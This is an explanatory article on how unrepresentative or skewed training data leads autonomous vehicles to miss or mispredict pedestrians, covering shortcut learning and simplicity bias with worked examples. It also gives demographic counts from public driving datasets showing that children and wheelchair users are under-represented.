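# Unrepresentative training data as a cause of failure in autonomous vehicles and other machines that share space with people

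## How autonomous vehicles learn about people, and what makes data unrepresentative

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or bus that senses the road and steers, accelerates and brakes by itself. Some already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has driven more than 200 million miles autonomously, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Smaller machines that move among people, such as delivery robots on pavements, use much of the same technology. All of these machines need to find people and anticipate what they will do, and they learn to do this mostly from recordings. Engineers collect sensor data on real streets, annotators label the people and objects in it, and a training program adjusts a model until its output matches the labels.

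Any set of recordings covers only some streets, hours and people. Training data are unrepresentative when people, behaviours or combinations of them appear in different proportions than they do where the machine is used. A car trained on such data may fail to detect wheelchair users, or its forecasts may rely on a rule that holds in the recordings but not on the street.

### One pedestrian, from the sensors to the brakes

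Suppose a woman walks toward a crossing without traffic lights while a driverless car approaches at 40 km/h. The car is 45 metres from the point where their paths meet, and she is 6 metres from it. In the classical design, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes as a sequential pipeline, separate pieces of software deal with her in turn.

An autonomous vehicle first registers a pedestrian through its sensors. The industry calls the vehicle that carries the sensors and that the system drives the "ego vehicle". Cameras capture signs and colours, including the colour of a pedestrian's coat. Lidar measures three-dimensional shape with laser beams, and radar tracks speed and works through rain and fog. Lidar emits its own light, so it can pick out a pedestrian next to a vehicle by night as well as by day, as Waymo (2026) wrote of its sixth-generation sensors.

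Detection turns the sensor data into a list of people and objects, each with a position, a size and a class such as "pedestrian". Developers nearly always use a learned model for this, because nobody has managed to write code that describes what a person looks like from every angle, in any clothing, or when partly hidden. A detector's miss rate is the share of people present whom it fails to find. Detectors can also mistake objects for people. According to *Crosswalk*, a documentation page for the open-source driving system Autoware, trees or poles are sometimes detected as pedestrians. To keep the car from stopping abruptly when this happens, an operator can set the software to ignore any stationary object that newly appears around a crossing with traffic lights. With this setting, the software would presumably also ignore a real person who is standing still and whom the detector finds late.

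Forecasting predicts where the woman will be over the next few seconds. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, a 2024 paper, treats this mainly as extending a person's past positions, seen from above, into a future path. Other forecasting models estimate the probability that the person will cross. The model in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) gave a probability of 0.78 for someone walking across a marked crosswalk in front of a stopped car, 0.23 for someone whose lower body was hidden behind parked cars, and 0.40, with high uncertainty, for someone who had paused beside parked cars.

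Engineers once wrote the rules for forecasting pedestrians' movements by hand. *Snapshot* (2024) cites the Social Force Model, in which goals attract walkers and obstacles repel them, and describes the later move to models learned from recordings. Some hand-written rules are still in use. According to ROS Index, a catalogue of robot software, Autoware's forecasting module by default makes no prediction for pedestrians around a crossing whose pedestrian light is red. This leaves much the same gap as a dataset in which nobody crosses on red, so writing a rule by hand does not by itself solve the problem.

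Rules written by engineers are easier to find in planning, the choice of the car's own path and speed. Autoware's rule for crossings compares the time the car and the person each need to reach the point where they would meet. In the documentation's example settings, the car drives on if it would arrive more than 4 seconds before the person, or if the person would arrive more than 13 seconds before the car. Otherwise, it plans a stop. Our imagined car needs about 4 seconds. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018) cites a mean walking speed of 1.49 metres per second on zebra crossings, and at that pace the woman also needs about 4 seconds, so the car should stop. But the rule applies only to people whose predicted path enters the area around the crossing, so if the car predicts that she will continue along the pavement, it leaves her out of the comparison.

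The last step, control, turns the plan into pressure on the brakes, and it normally involves no learning about people. Its success depends on how early the other steps finish. To stop 5 metres short of the meeting point, the car must slow by 1.5 metres per second every second if it brakes at once. If it brakes two seconds later, it must slow by 3.5 metres per second every second. After three seconds, the required rate is above 9, about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. Autoware has an option to cancel a planned stop that would need more braking than a set limit.

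### Systems that merge the steps

End-to-end systems replace some or all of this chain with one learned model that turns sensor data into steering and acceleration. Engineers train the model as a single optimisation problem, so an error in the final driving leads to adjustments throughout, including in how the model handles raw pixels. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the turning point to 2024, when Tesla replaced the whole stack from camera to actuator with one neural network in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. The approach is attractive partly because developers may optimise separate modules for the wrong targets. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a detector may be tuned to metrics only weakly related to good planning.

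The term "end-to-end" covers different kinds of system. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) distinguishes methods that omit detection and forecasting from methods that learn them as auxiliary tasks. Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end even if it keeps an explicit list of objects, as long as the driving objective shapes that list. Waymo's design is mixed in this way. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), an encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned features, and a decoder then forecasts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectories. Training adjusts the whole model, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory.

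Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). He has a commercial interest in distinguishing Waymo from its competitors, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* plays down the difference.

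Merging the steps mostly changes where an engineer can see a fault caused by unrepresentative data. If the car has an object list, an engineer can look up the moment in question and find that the woman is missing from the list. A network that maps pixels straight to steering has no such list. The labels in its training data may also be what a human driver did near a pedestrian, instead of a box that an annotator drew around her. The recordings then need adequate examples of driver behavior as well as of the people the cameras saw.

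### Training reduces the average error

Whatever the architecture, training on labelled examples works in roughly the same way. The model makes a prediction, a formula scores how far the prediction lies from the label, and the training program changes the model slightly so that the score improves. Over *n* examples the program tries to make this quantity small:

average error = (error on example 1 + error on example 2 + … + error on example *n*) / *n*

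The same average can be split by subgroup, that is, by sets of cases that share an attribute, such as children or wheelchair users at night:

average error = Σ (share of subgroup *g* in the data) × (average error on subgroup *g*)

Each group counts toward that sum in proportion to its share of the dataset. Suppose wheelchair users make up 0.2% of the labelled people, and a detector misses 5% of everybody. If a change to the model lowers the miss rate for everyone else to 4.9% but raises it for wheelchair users to 50%, the overall miss rate still falls, from 5% to 4.99%. A training procedure based only on the average would accept that change. The outcome is rarely this stark, because real training programs use smoother measures of error than a count of misses, and what helps one group often helps another, but optimizing the average does not rule it out. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation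 in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, a study led from the European Commission's research centre, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) note that, in general, a category with few samples is harder for a model to learn.

Labeling errors are a separate problem from unrepresentative data. A blog post by the security company Sophos describes a public driving dataset in which 217 images, 1.4% of the total, had no labels even though they contained cars, trucks, street lights or pedestrians. Training on images with unlabeled pedestrians teaches a model to treat people as background, even if the dataset contains the same mix of people and objects as real streets.

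### The held-out test set and the operating domain

Developers keep some labelled examples back from training and measure the model's error on them to see whether it has learned anything beyond its training examples. This held-out test set is good at exposing a model that has merely memorised its training images, but poor at exposing unrepresentative data, because the test examples usually come from the same recordings and have the same gaps. If the recording cars hardly ever passed a wheelchair user, the average test error contains almost no information about how the model handles wheelchair users. Outsiders often cannot check a test set for such gaps, because most public driving datasets began as research competitions whose organisers withhold the test labels. For that reason, Fernández Llorca and colleagues could generally add attributes such as age and skin tone only to the portions meant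 for training and tuning.

Distribution shift is a statistical difference between the training data and the conditions in which a system is used. It can occur when a car is used in a new place. Rasouli and Tsotsos report research in which Indian pedestrians accepted gaps in traffic of 2 to 8 seconds and Germans accepted gaps of 2 to 7, and they add that traffic culture also varies between town and countryside within a country. A car's own driving can also cause shift. Guan and colleagues describe how a model trained to imitate human drivers, once it deviates from what they would have done, enters situations that are rare in the recordings, where its errors compound. For example, a car that brakes a little late ends up closer to a pedestrian than the careful drivers in its training data did.

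A vehicle's training data is unrepresentative when it doesn't reflect the vehicle's operating domain, which is the places, conditions and road users its makers designed it for (the industry says "operational design domain"). Waymo opened in Austin in March 2025 inside a fixed boundary, and Nebot and Berrio Perez write that it widened the area as operating data confirmed the system's performance. Such limits reduce distribution shift, since a car that never leaves Phoenix doesn't need examples of snow. They help less with people, because everyone who lives, works or visits inside the boundary belongs to the operating domain, including a child in a dinosaur costume and a man pushing a shopping cart down the middle of the street.

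### Three defects that call for different remedies

Training data can be unrepresentative because it contains too few examples of a group. Fernández Llorca and colleagues found children, wheelchair users and users of personal mobility devices extremely under-represented in the six datasets they examined. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) lists imbalanced distributions among the recurring limitations of 78 datasets. A detector trained on few examples of wheelchair users can be a second or two late in detecting one who comes out from between parked cars at dusk. The obvious remedy is more recordings of wheelchair users.

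*A behaviour is over-represented.* This can happen even when every group appears in the right numbers. If a company records mostly at city-centre crossings with traffic lights, where people wait at the kerb until the light changes, a forecaster trained on that data will tend to predict that someone at the kerb will stay there. On a suburban road with no crossing nearby, a person at the kerb is more likely to be waiting for a gap in traffic to cross. Filming more people at the same crossings would make the problem worse.

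*Two features occur together more often in the data than in the world.* Suppose the recording car passes a school each afternoon just as pupils in red jackets cross the road, while elsewhere on the route most people wear other colours and keep to the pavement. The dataset may contain the right number of red jackets and the right number of crossings, but too many of the crossings are by people in red jackets. Counting either feature alone will not reveal this. A forecaster that treats red as a sign of crossing will score better on these recordings than one that ignores colour.

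The clothing-colour case is an illustration, and there is no known documented case of a deployed vehicle relying on clothing colour in this way. This is fairly weak evidence that none has, since few people are in a position to check. Jie Zhang, who co-wrote a King's College London study of pedestrian detectors, said in Government Technology's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?* that manufacturers do not release details of their detection software. And Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled the colour of vehicles but not of clothes.

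Appearance and crossing behaviour are sometimes correlated. UT Austin's *Unyielding Bias* reports a study in which pedestrians who appeared to be male, homeless, or Black or brown more often crossed outside the crosswalk or against the signal. That correlation held in the places observed but may not hold in another city, and it may be caused by something else, such as the distance between crossings. A forecasting model trained on those streets could reduce its average error by using skin tone or worn-out clothing as predictors, and it would still use them on streets where the correlation is absent.

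### Why matching the population is not enough

A dataset that avoids all three defects and matches the operating domain in every proportion could still be inadequate for safety, because rare cases need more examples than their share supplies. If wheelchair users are 0.2% of the people on the street, a sample of 10,000 people with the same proportion includes 20 of them, and if a tenth of those encounters happen at night, only two are at night. But a detector has to detect wheelchair users at as many distances and angles, and behind as many obstacles, as anyone else.

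The same difficulty affects measurement. If a detector finds all 20 wheelchair users in a test set, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, because a detector that bad would find all 20 about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 wheelchair users and no misses. A sample that follows population shares would have to include about 150,000 people to contain that many wheelchair users, and more if several images show the same person, since those are not independent trials.

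Developers therefore deliberately train on a higher proportion of rare situations than vehicles meet on the road. In the two-phase training that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, the model first imitates ordinary human driving, in which unusual situations are rare or absent. Engineers then train it further on rare cases from the fleet and on synthetic scenes, including atypical pedestrian behaviour. This makes the data less representative, which is usually worthwhile for detection but can distort forecasting. If half the people in the enriched data step out suddenly, but only one in a hundred does so on the street, the forecaster will predict far too many crossings, and the car will brake for people who are merely standing there, unless developers correct the predicted probabilities to match the rates in the operating domain.

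## How a skewed dataset becomes a spurious rule

A forecaster can learn to treat dark clothing as a sign that someone will cross, even if people in dark clothing cross no more often than anyone else at each recording site. The following invented example uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Two streets and 10,000 clips

A company records 10,000 short clips of people at the kerb. Half come from a crossing outside a railway station, where 80% of people wear dark clothes and 90% cross. The other half come from a residential street, where 20% wear dark clothes and 10% cross. Within each place, clothing colour and crossing are independent, so at the station 90% of people cross whether their clothes are light or dark.

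| Place | Clothing | Crossed | Did not cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station | Dark | 3,600 | 400 |
| Station | Light | 900 | 100 |
| Residential street | Dark | 100 | 900 |
| Residential street | Light | 400 | 3,600 |
| Both together | Dark | 3,700 | 1,300 |
| Both together | Light | 1,300 | 3,700 |

The engineers pool the clips and crop each image to the pedestrian, which removes the street from the model's input. In the pooled data, 74% of dark-clothed people cross and 26% of light-clothed people do. Half of all the people cross, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, while predicting from colour alone is right 74% of the time. Colour improves the predictions because a clip of someone in dark clothes is more likely to come from the station, where most people cross. Colour is therefore a proxy cue, a feature that predicts the outcome only because it accompanies something else in the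 data.

Now the car drives in a new district where 80% of people wear light clothes and half of each group cross. Out of 1,000 people, 500 cross, and 400 of those are in light clothes. The rule misses all 400, which is 80% of the crossers. It also predicts a crossing for 100 dark-clothed people who stay where they are. Overall, it does no better than chance, with 50% of its predictions correct.

The rule was already failing on the training data. On the residential street it misses the 400 light-clothed crossers, again 80% of everyone who crosses there. But most people on that street wear light clothes and stay on the pavement, so the rule's accuracy there is 74%, the same as at the station. Checking accuracy place by place would therefore not reveal the problem, but checking the miss rate for crossers would.

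Giving the model the whole picture would not necessarily help. Place alone predicts crossing with 90% accuracy in these clips, so the model could stop using colour and learn instead that people cross in front of stations. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar failure in medicine. A model detected pneumonia from X-rays at several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

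### Adding body pose

Real forecasters use more than colour. Suppose the model also has a cue from body pose, such as a forward lean or a lifted foot. The natural unit for combining the two is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of crossing divided by the probability of not crossing. Zero means 50%, and positive values favour crossing. If colour and pose are independent given the outcome (among people who cross, those in dark clothes show the pose no more often than the others, and likewise among people who don't), their contributions add:

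log-odds of crossing = log-odds of the base rate + contribution of colour + contribution of pose

Half the people in the clips cross, so the base rate contributes zero. Dark clothes contribute ln(0.74/0.26), about 1.05, and light clothes contribute −1.05. A pose cue that is right 80% of the time contributes ln(0.80/0.20), about 1.39, and one that is right 70% of the time contributes about 0.85. For a person whose pose points to crossing, the model's estimates are then:

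| Accuracy of the pose cue | Dark clothes | Light clothes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 + 1.05 = 2.43, or 92% | 1.39 − 1.05 = 0.34, or 58% |
| 70% | 0.85 + 1.05 = 1.89, or 87% | 0.85 − 1.05 = −0.20, or 45% |

When pose and colour conflict, only the better pose cue outweighs colour. A pose cue might well be as weak as the other one at a distance, where a pedestrian's legs cover only a few pixels. If pose is less accurate than colour, which is 74% accurate, it never changes the yes-or-no prediction. With the weaker cue, the model would therefore still miss 80% of crossers in the new district, although pose alone would miss only 30%.

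The effect remains even with the better cue. A planner that slowed the car only for probabilities above 60% would slow for the person in the dark coat but not for the person in the light coat, even if both had the same pose. If the pose cue improves from 70% to 80% as the car gets closer, the forecast for the person in the light coat flips late, when the car needs to brake much harder.

### Why training favours easily learned cues

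This arithmetic assumes a model that gives each cue exactly the weight the data justify. Neural networks often do not.

Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify the pictures by location instead of shape, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Both rules fitted every training example, so the network had no basis for choosing the one its makers intended. Testing it on held-out pictures with the same layout would not have revealed which rule it had learned.

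When several rules fit the training data, training tends to settle on the simplest, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler if a boundary based on it needs fewer straight pieces to separate the two classes. The researchers built images by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. When the researchers shuffled the photographs among the images, the networks' outputs hardly changed, even though one of those networks could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

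In another of their experiments, the networks could use a simple cue that was right 95% of the time or complex cues that were right 100% of the time. They used only the simple cue, so their error was about 5%. A company could therefore collect data in which body pose predicts crossing better than colour does and still get a model that relies on colour.

These datasets were artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that researchers had shown the extreme form of the bias on semi-synthetic data because features are easier to define there. In real images the bias is probably a matter of degree. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measured it that way by separating a cue's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract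 it. They showed a common image network pictures of a circle and a square, each with a colour that carried information about the class. When the circle was large enough, the network over-relied on its colour even if the square's colour was more predictive. In their other experiments, deeper networks showed more of this bias and purely linear models little.

A coat fills much of a cropped pedestrian image, while the angle of a foot or a turn of the head takes up very little. If Hermann and colleagues' result applies to such images, a model will give the coat's colour more weight than its log-odds of 1.05 justify, and a pose cue that is right 80% of the time may not outweigh it.

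### Birds on the wrong background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known controlled experiment on spurious rules. The researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land to make a dataset called Waterbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds were on water and 95% of landbirds were on land. Only 56 images showed a waterbird on land. The researchers then trained a standard image network to tell the two kinds of bird apart.

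After 300 passes through the data, the network classified every training image correctly, including those 56. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with each combination of bird and background weighted by its share of the training set, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations. The gap between perfect training accuracy and 60% suggests that the network had largely memorised the exceptions instead of learning what a waterbird looks like.

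When training stopped after a single pass, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst combination was 6.7%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the network must have been following the background almost always. It learned this easy cue first, and most of its learning about the exceptions came later. In a separate comparison with tuned settings, reweighting the data toward the rare combinations raised accuracy on the worst combination from 63.7% to 88.0%.

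Waterbirds is a small dataset with a much stronger skew than the 74 to 26 split in the clothing example, so its numbers are a poor guide to the size of the effect on a street. It does show that a model can have high average accuracy and still fail almost completely on one combination. Later researchers corrected some of its labels and tested how reliable the remedies are. The 2025 paper *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species within the minority group, and most of the methods it compared lost noticeable accuracy on the worst combination. By analogy, a forecaster repaired with clips of commuters in light clothing might still fail on schoolchildren in light clothing.

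### Too few examples, or the wrong association

Unlike the shortage of wheelchair users, the clothing example shows a model learning something false from plenty of data. Half the people in the example wear light clothes, and 1,300 of them cross.

More clips from the same two places would only strengthen the rule. With 100 clips, the share of dark-clothed people who cross could easily fall anywhere between 62% and 86% by chance. With 10,000, it will almost always fall between 72% and 76%, so the association looks more certain. Geirhos and colleagues found that shortcut opportunities remain even when datasets grow by orders of magnitude.

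Suppose the company instead adds 5,000 clips from the new district, a different kind of place. Colour alone is then right only 66% of the time, and light clothes contribute about −0.55 in log-odds rather than −1.05. The pose cue, at 0.85, now outweighs them, and the model estimates a 57% chance that a light-clothed person with a crossing pose will cross. Another 5,000 clips split equally between the station and the residential street would have left the estimate at 45%.

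The two problems can occur together. A wheelchair user moving backwards, for example, is rare in most recordings and also contradicts a learned rule that people travel the way they face. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, simplicity bias can harm a group whose images are more complex for the model.

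### What pretraining fixes

Many developers now start with a large model pretrained on millions or billions of images, then fine-tune it by training it further on their own data. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) found in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that pretraining helps with conditions missing from the developer's data but does little about false associations within it. A fine-tuned model may therefore still rely on people's coats to detect them.

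They first proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features much as the log-odds sum above does. After training, its weights split into two parts:

final weights = part fixed by the new data + part of the starting weights that the new data cannot change

If every clip were from daytime, the clips would contain no information about how to handle darkness, so the model would keep whatever it had learned about night in pretraining. But coat colour does vary in the clips, along with crossing, so training on them sets the weight on colour and overwrites whatever the model had previously learned about coats.

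Experiments on larger networks gave the same result. The researchers tinted photographs so that the tint was correlated with the label during training but not at test time. Pretrained networks were hardly more robust to this change than networks trained from scratch. Pretraining did help substantially when the tint was new at test time.

They also tried a remedy on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A network trained on it to recognise blond hair tends to use gender as a cue. The researchers edited photographs of women to make a second version of each that differed only in hair colour. Fine-tuning a pretrained network on just 64 of these images made it more robust than fine-tuning it on CelebA's full training set of more than 160,000. When the problem is a false association, the relationships within the data can therefore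 matter far more than the amount of data.

General-purpose models that answer questions about images also make errors of this kind without any fine-tuning. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 cases in which a misleading cue produced a wrong answer. In one, a model answered that it was raining because the image showed an umbrella, despite the bright sunshine. They tested 15 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the questions from these cases. None got more than 37.9% right, which is below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

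Those scores exaggerate how often the problem occurs, because the researchers started from questions that one model, GPT-4o, had already got wrong. They kept 124 of its 11,225 errors, about 1%, though their strict filters probably discarded some real cases. All 15 models also have newer successors. Still, models from several companies failed on the same questions, which suggests that they had learned similar associations. Fine-tuning one model on synthetic examples of some of these cues raised its accuracy on unseen cues to 78.4% but lowered its performance on ordinary questions by 14%. Yang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models depend on shortcuts for part of their normal performance.

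Work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how such models may keep relying on a familiar background even when the object usually seen with it is absent or the image contradicts the association. The same happens with text. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers filtered restaurant reviews so that every review mentioning "ambiance" was positive and every other review was negative, and the model learned to predict a positive review from the word. None of these experiments involved a driving system, so although they show that pretrained models can acquire spurious rules, they don't show how often a car's software does.

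### When appearance is real evidence

Making a forecaster ignore appearance altogether would throw away useful information. A school crossing guard in uniform is much more likely to step into the road than a parent waiting at the same kerb, and a car that detects the uniform can slow down earlier.

The uniform and the coat predict crossing for different reasons. The guard's job explains both the uniform and the steps into the road, at other schools too. So if an engineer compares people at the same place and time of day, the uniform should still predict who steps out. Coat colour has no predictive value in the same comparison, because it predicted crossing only through its association with the place. A useful cue stays predictive when the surroundings change, at least throughout the operating domain.

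A correlation can be spurious even when it exists in the real world, as with waterbirds, which spend more time on water than other birds do. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, distinguishes such correlations from those created by how people collect data, and it counts both as spurious when the feature is irrelevant to the task. Relevance depends on what the model is for, so the background would be the right cue for a model meant to identify habitats.

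An imperfect cue can be worth using. Hermann and colleagues note that when two cues are correlated, even an ideal model may rely somewhat on the less predictive one, so they counted only reliance beyond that level as bias. If a car drove only on the two streets in the example, in the same proportions, and saw only cropped pedestrians, using colour would improve its average forecast. But a car relying on colour would also miss four out of five people crossing the residential street, and the better average would not justify this in a vehicle that can injure the people it misses.

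The uniform can become a spurious cue as well. If the training clips contain many guards and few road workers, the model may learn that anyone in high-visibility yellow is about to step into the road, and the car will brake for workers standing on the pavement. In a country where guards wear something else, the same model may not recognise them.

Software can help find candidate rules but not judge them. *SPELUNKA* (2026) presents a tool that searches for unexpected associations in models that handle images and text. The tool works from frequencies and, according to the paper, does not assess whether an association is harmful or relevant in context. A frequency count would flag both the guard's uniform and the commuter's dark coat. To distinguish the two cases, an engineer needs recordings from many places, with labels for both clothing and location.

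## Who and what is missing from driving datasets

Research on automated driving relies mostly on three public datasets: KITTI, from around Karlsruhe, Germany; nuScenes, from Boston and Singapore; and the Waymo Open Dataset, from a few American cities. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, counted more than 600 datasets of real driving since 2012, from nearly 50 countries, but a few of them receive nearly all the citations.

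Dataset makers can leave people out when they plan the drives, choose which moments to keep, decide what to label, and protect the privacy of those they filmed.

### Choosing streets and hours

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset made by the company nuTonomy in two cities with dense traffic. The routes pass through residential, industrial and green areas, by day and night and in rain. But only 11.6% of the labelled frames are night scenes, and most of the data comes from intersections. A forecasting model trained on it has far more examples of people at intersections than of people halfway along a block.

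The season in which a dataset is recorded affects what the people in it are wearing. The Tsinghua-Daimler dataset shows cyclists in Beijing in cold weather, and annotators working for Fernández Llorca and colleagues could not tell the skin tone of 48% of the people in it, probably because the riders wore so much clothing. A model trained only on that dataset would have few examples of summer clothing to learn from.

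When volunteers do the driving, a few of them can supply most of the data. *BATON* (2026) presents a dataset on how control passes between drivers and driver-assistance software. Five of its 150 drivers supplied 31.3% of the hours and the top twenty supplied 60.1%, so most of the driving took place on the streets those twenty people use.

### Choosing which moments to keep

Labelling is expensive, so dataset makers label only part of what they record. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each by hand from 15 hours of driving, favouring construction sites, ambulances, jaywalkers and other difficult situations. This gives a detector more rare cases to learn from, but it makes the dataset unreliable for estimating how often people jaywalk.

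*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo's engineers built a public dataset of 4,021 short driving segments showing rare situations. Their driving logs were too large to review by hand, so they searched them using rules for situations such as pedestrians crossing in poor visibility or behaving in a way that calls for emergency action. In one batch of 6.39 million miles, the search picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of that, or about 0.03% of the total. None of the listed rules refers to a pedestrian's age or disability.

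The rules work on labels that Waymo's software generates automatically, including detections and forecasts. If the software misses a pedestrian, a rule has no label to match, so the search will tend to overlook some of the cases a detector could learn most from. The engineers also chose some scenes by hand and used Google's Gemini model to look for unusual objects, which may recover a few of these cases.

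Automatic tagging has similar gaps. Yoo and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model that interprets images, to tag the weather in driving scenes from northern Europe. It tagged fog in 96 of 100 images of dense fog by day but in only 9 of 100 images of light fog at night. An engineer who used those tags to find pedestrians on foggy nights would miss most of the scenes with light fog.

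### Discarding what does not fit

Treviranus (2017), in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, describes a friend with cerebral palsy who pushes himself backwards in his wheelchair with his feet. He moves faster than most pedestrians and cranes his neck to see where he is going. She argues that analysts remove people like him when they clean their data, because they look for dominant patterns and treat extreme cases as noise. For example, an engineer who assumed that the detector had confused front and back might delete every track in which a person faces one way and moves the other, including her friend's.

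Treviranus makes an argument but does not measure how often this happens. Some published papers do report leaving out rare or awkward material, though not disabled people. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) and *SalienDet* (2023) both dropped the "animal" category because animals appeared so rarely. *R-AGNO-RPN* (2020) skipped the night scenes in nuScenes because of lens flare and image noise.

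### Labels and privacy

The nuScenes annotators used 23 categories, including adult, child, wheelchair and stroller, but the official detection challenge scores only 10. A table in the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) shows that the challenge merges children with adults as "pedestrian" and leaves out wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices, such as e-scooters and Segways. A detector could therefore miss every wheelchair user without lowering its score.

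nuScenes contains few children or wheelchair users. *data card nuScenes* reprints the makers' counts: 208,240 boxes around adults, 2,066 around children, 503 around wheelchair users and 395 around users of personal mobility devices. Annotators labelled two frames per second, so someone in view for a whole scene has about 40 boxes, and the 503 boxes could represent as few as 13 wheelchair users. They labelled only objects that at least one lidar or radar point had hit, which excludes some distant and hidden people.

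A few specialised datasets cover disabled people. *PMMA* (2026) presents one on mobility aids and mentions an earlier one, recorded inside a hospital, that has no outdoor scenes. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing datasets record only that a wheelchair is present, although wheelchairs vary in frame, propulsion and appearance. Its own dataset distinguishes manual from powered chairs but has only 467 images, all for evaluation.

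Ahmed and colleagues blurred the faces in those images. Blurring probably protects disabled people less than others, since neighbours may recognise the only person on their street with a particular powered wheelchair. Yoo and colleagues warn that driving data can also reveal where people live and their daily routines, so dataset makers have reason to be cautious about filming near homes and, presumably, schools. It is not known how many children or disabled people are missing from datasets for this reason.

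Protecting privacy can also conflict with checking for gaps. *BATON* collected no demographic attributes and acknowledges that its released data cannot be used to evaluate fairness between demographic groups.

### The Joint Research Centre's count

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and their partners tried to measure who appears in six public datasets (Fernández Llorca et al., *Journal of Big Data*, 2024). Annotators labelled the age, sex, skin tone and means of transport of more than 90,000 people, and whether each was in a group. They also labelled the type and colour of more than 50,000 vehicles.

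The datasets contained about 507,000 labelled people, but most were too small in the image to judge. The researchers used only people whose bounding box covered at least 6,000 pixels (roughly 55 by 110), which left about 108,000, or one in five.

Five annotators first trained together on 15 images from each dataset, writing down their own labels and then comparing and discussing them. They then worked separately, but all five labelled the same set of about 5,800 people so that the researchers could measure agreement. They could choose "unknown" if the image was unclear or if they felt they were relying on a stereotype.

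The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.91 for whether someone was in a group, 0.84 for means of transport, 0.62 for sex, 0.49 for skin tone and 0.42 for age. Kappa for age is low despite 94.7% observed agreement because nearly everyone in the images is an adult, which put chance agreement at 90.9%. Skin tone was harder to judge, and all five annotators chose the same label for only 53% of people.

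The shares they found, as percentages of the people annotated in each dataset, were:

| Dataset | Children | Wheelchair users | Personal mobility devices | Dark skin | Light skin | Skin tone unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (Germany) | 2.71 | 0 | 0 | 2.06 | 88.64 | 6.95 |
| Tsinghua-Daimler (Beijing) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 46.76 | 48.12 |
| CityPersons (mostly Germany) | 2.34 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 3.06 | 78.33 | 15.54 |
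| EuroCity Persons (12 European countries) | 1.32 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 1.94 | 62.49 | 33.02 |
| BDD100K (United States) | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 11.84 | 56.87 | 28.81 |
| nuImages (Boston and Singapore) | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 18.01 | 68.74 | 11.48 |

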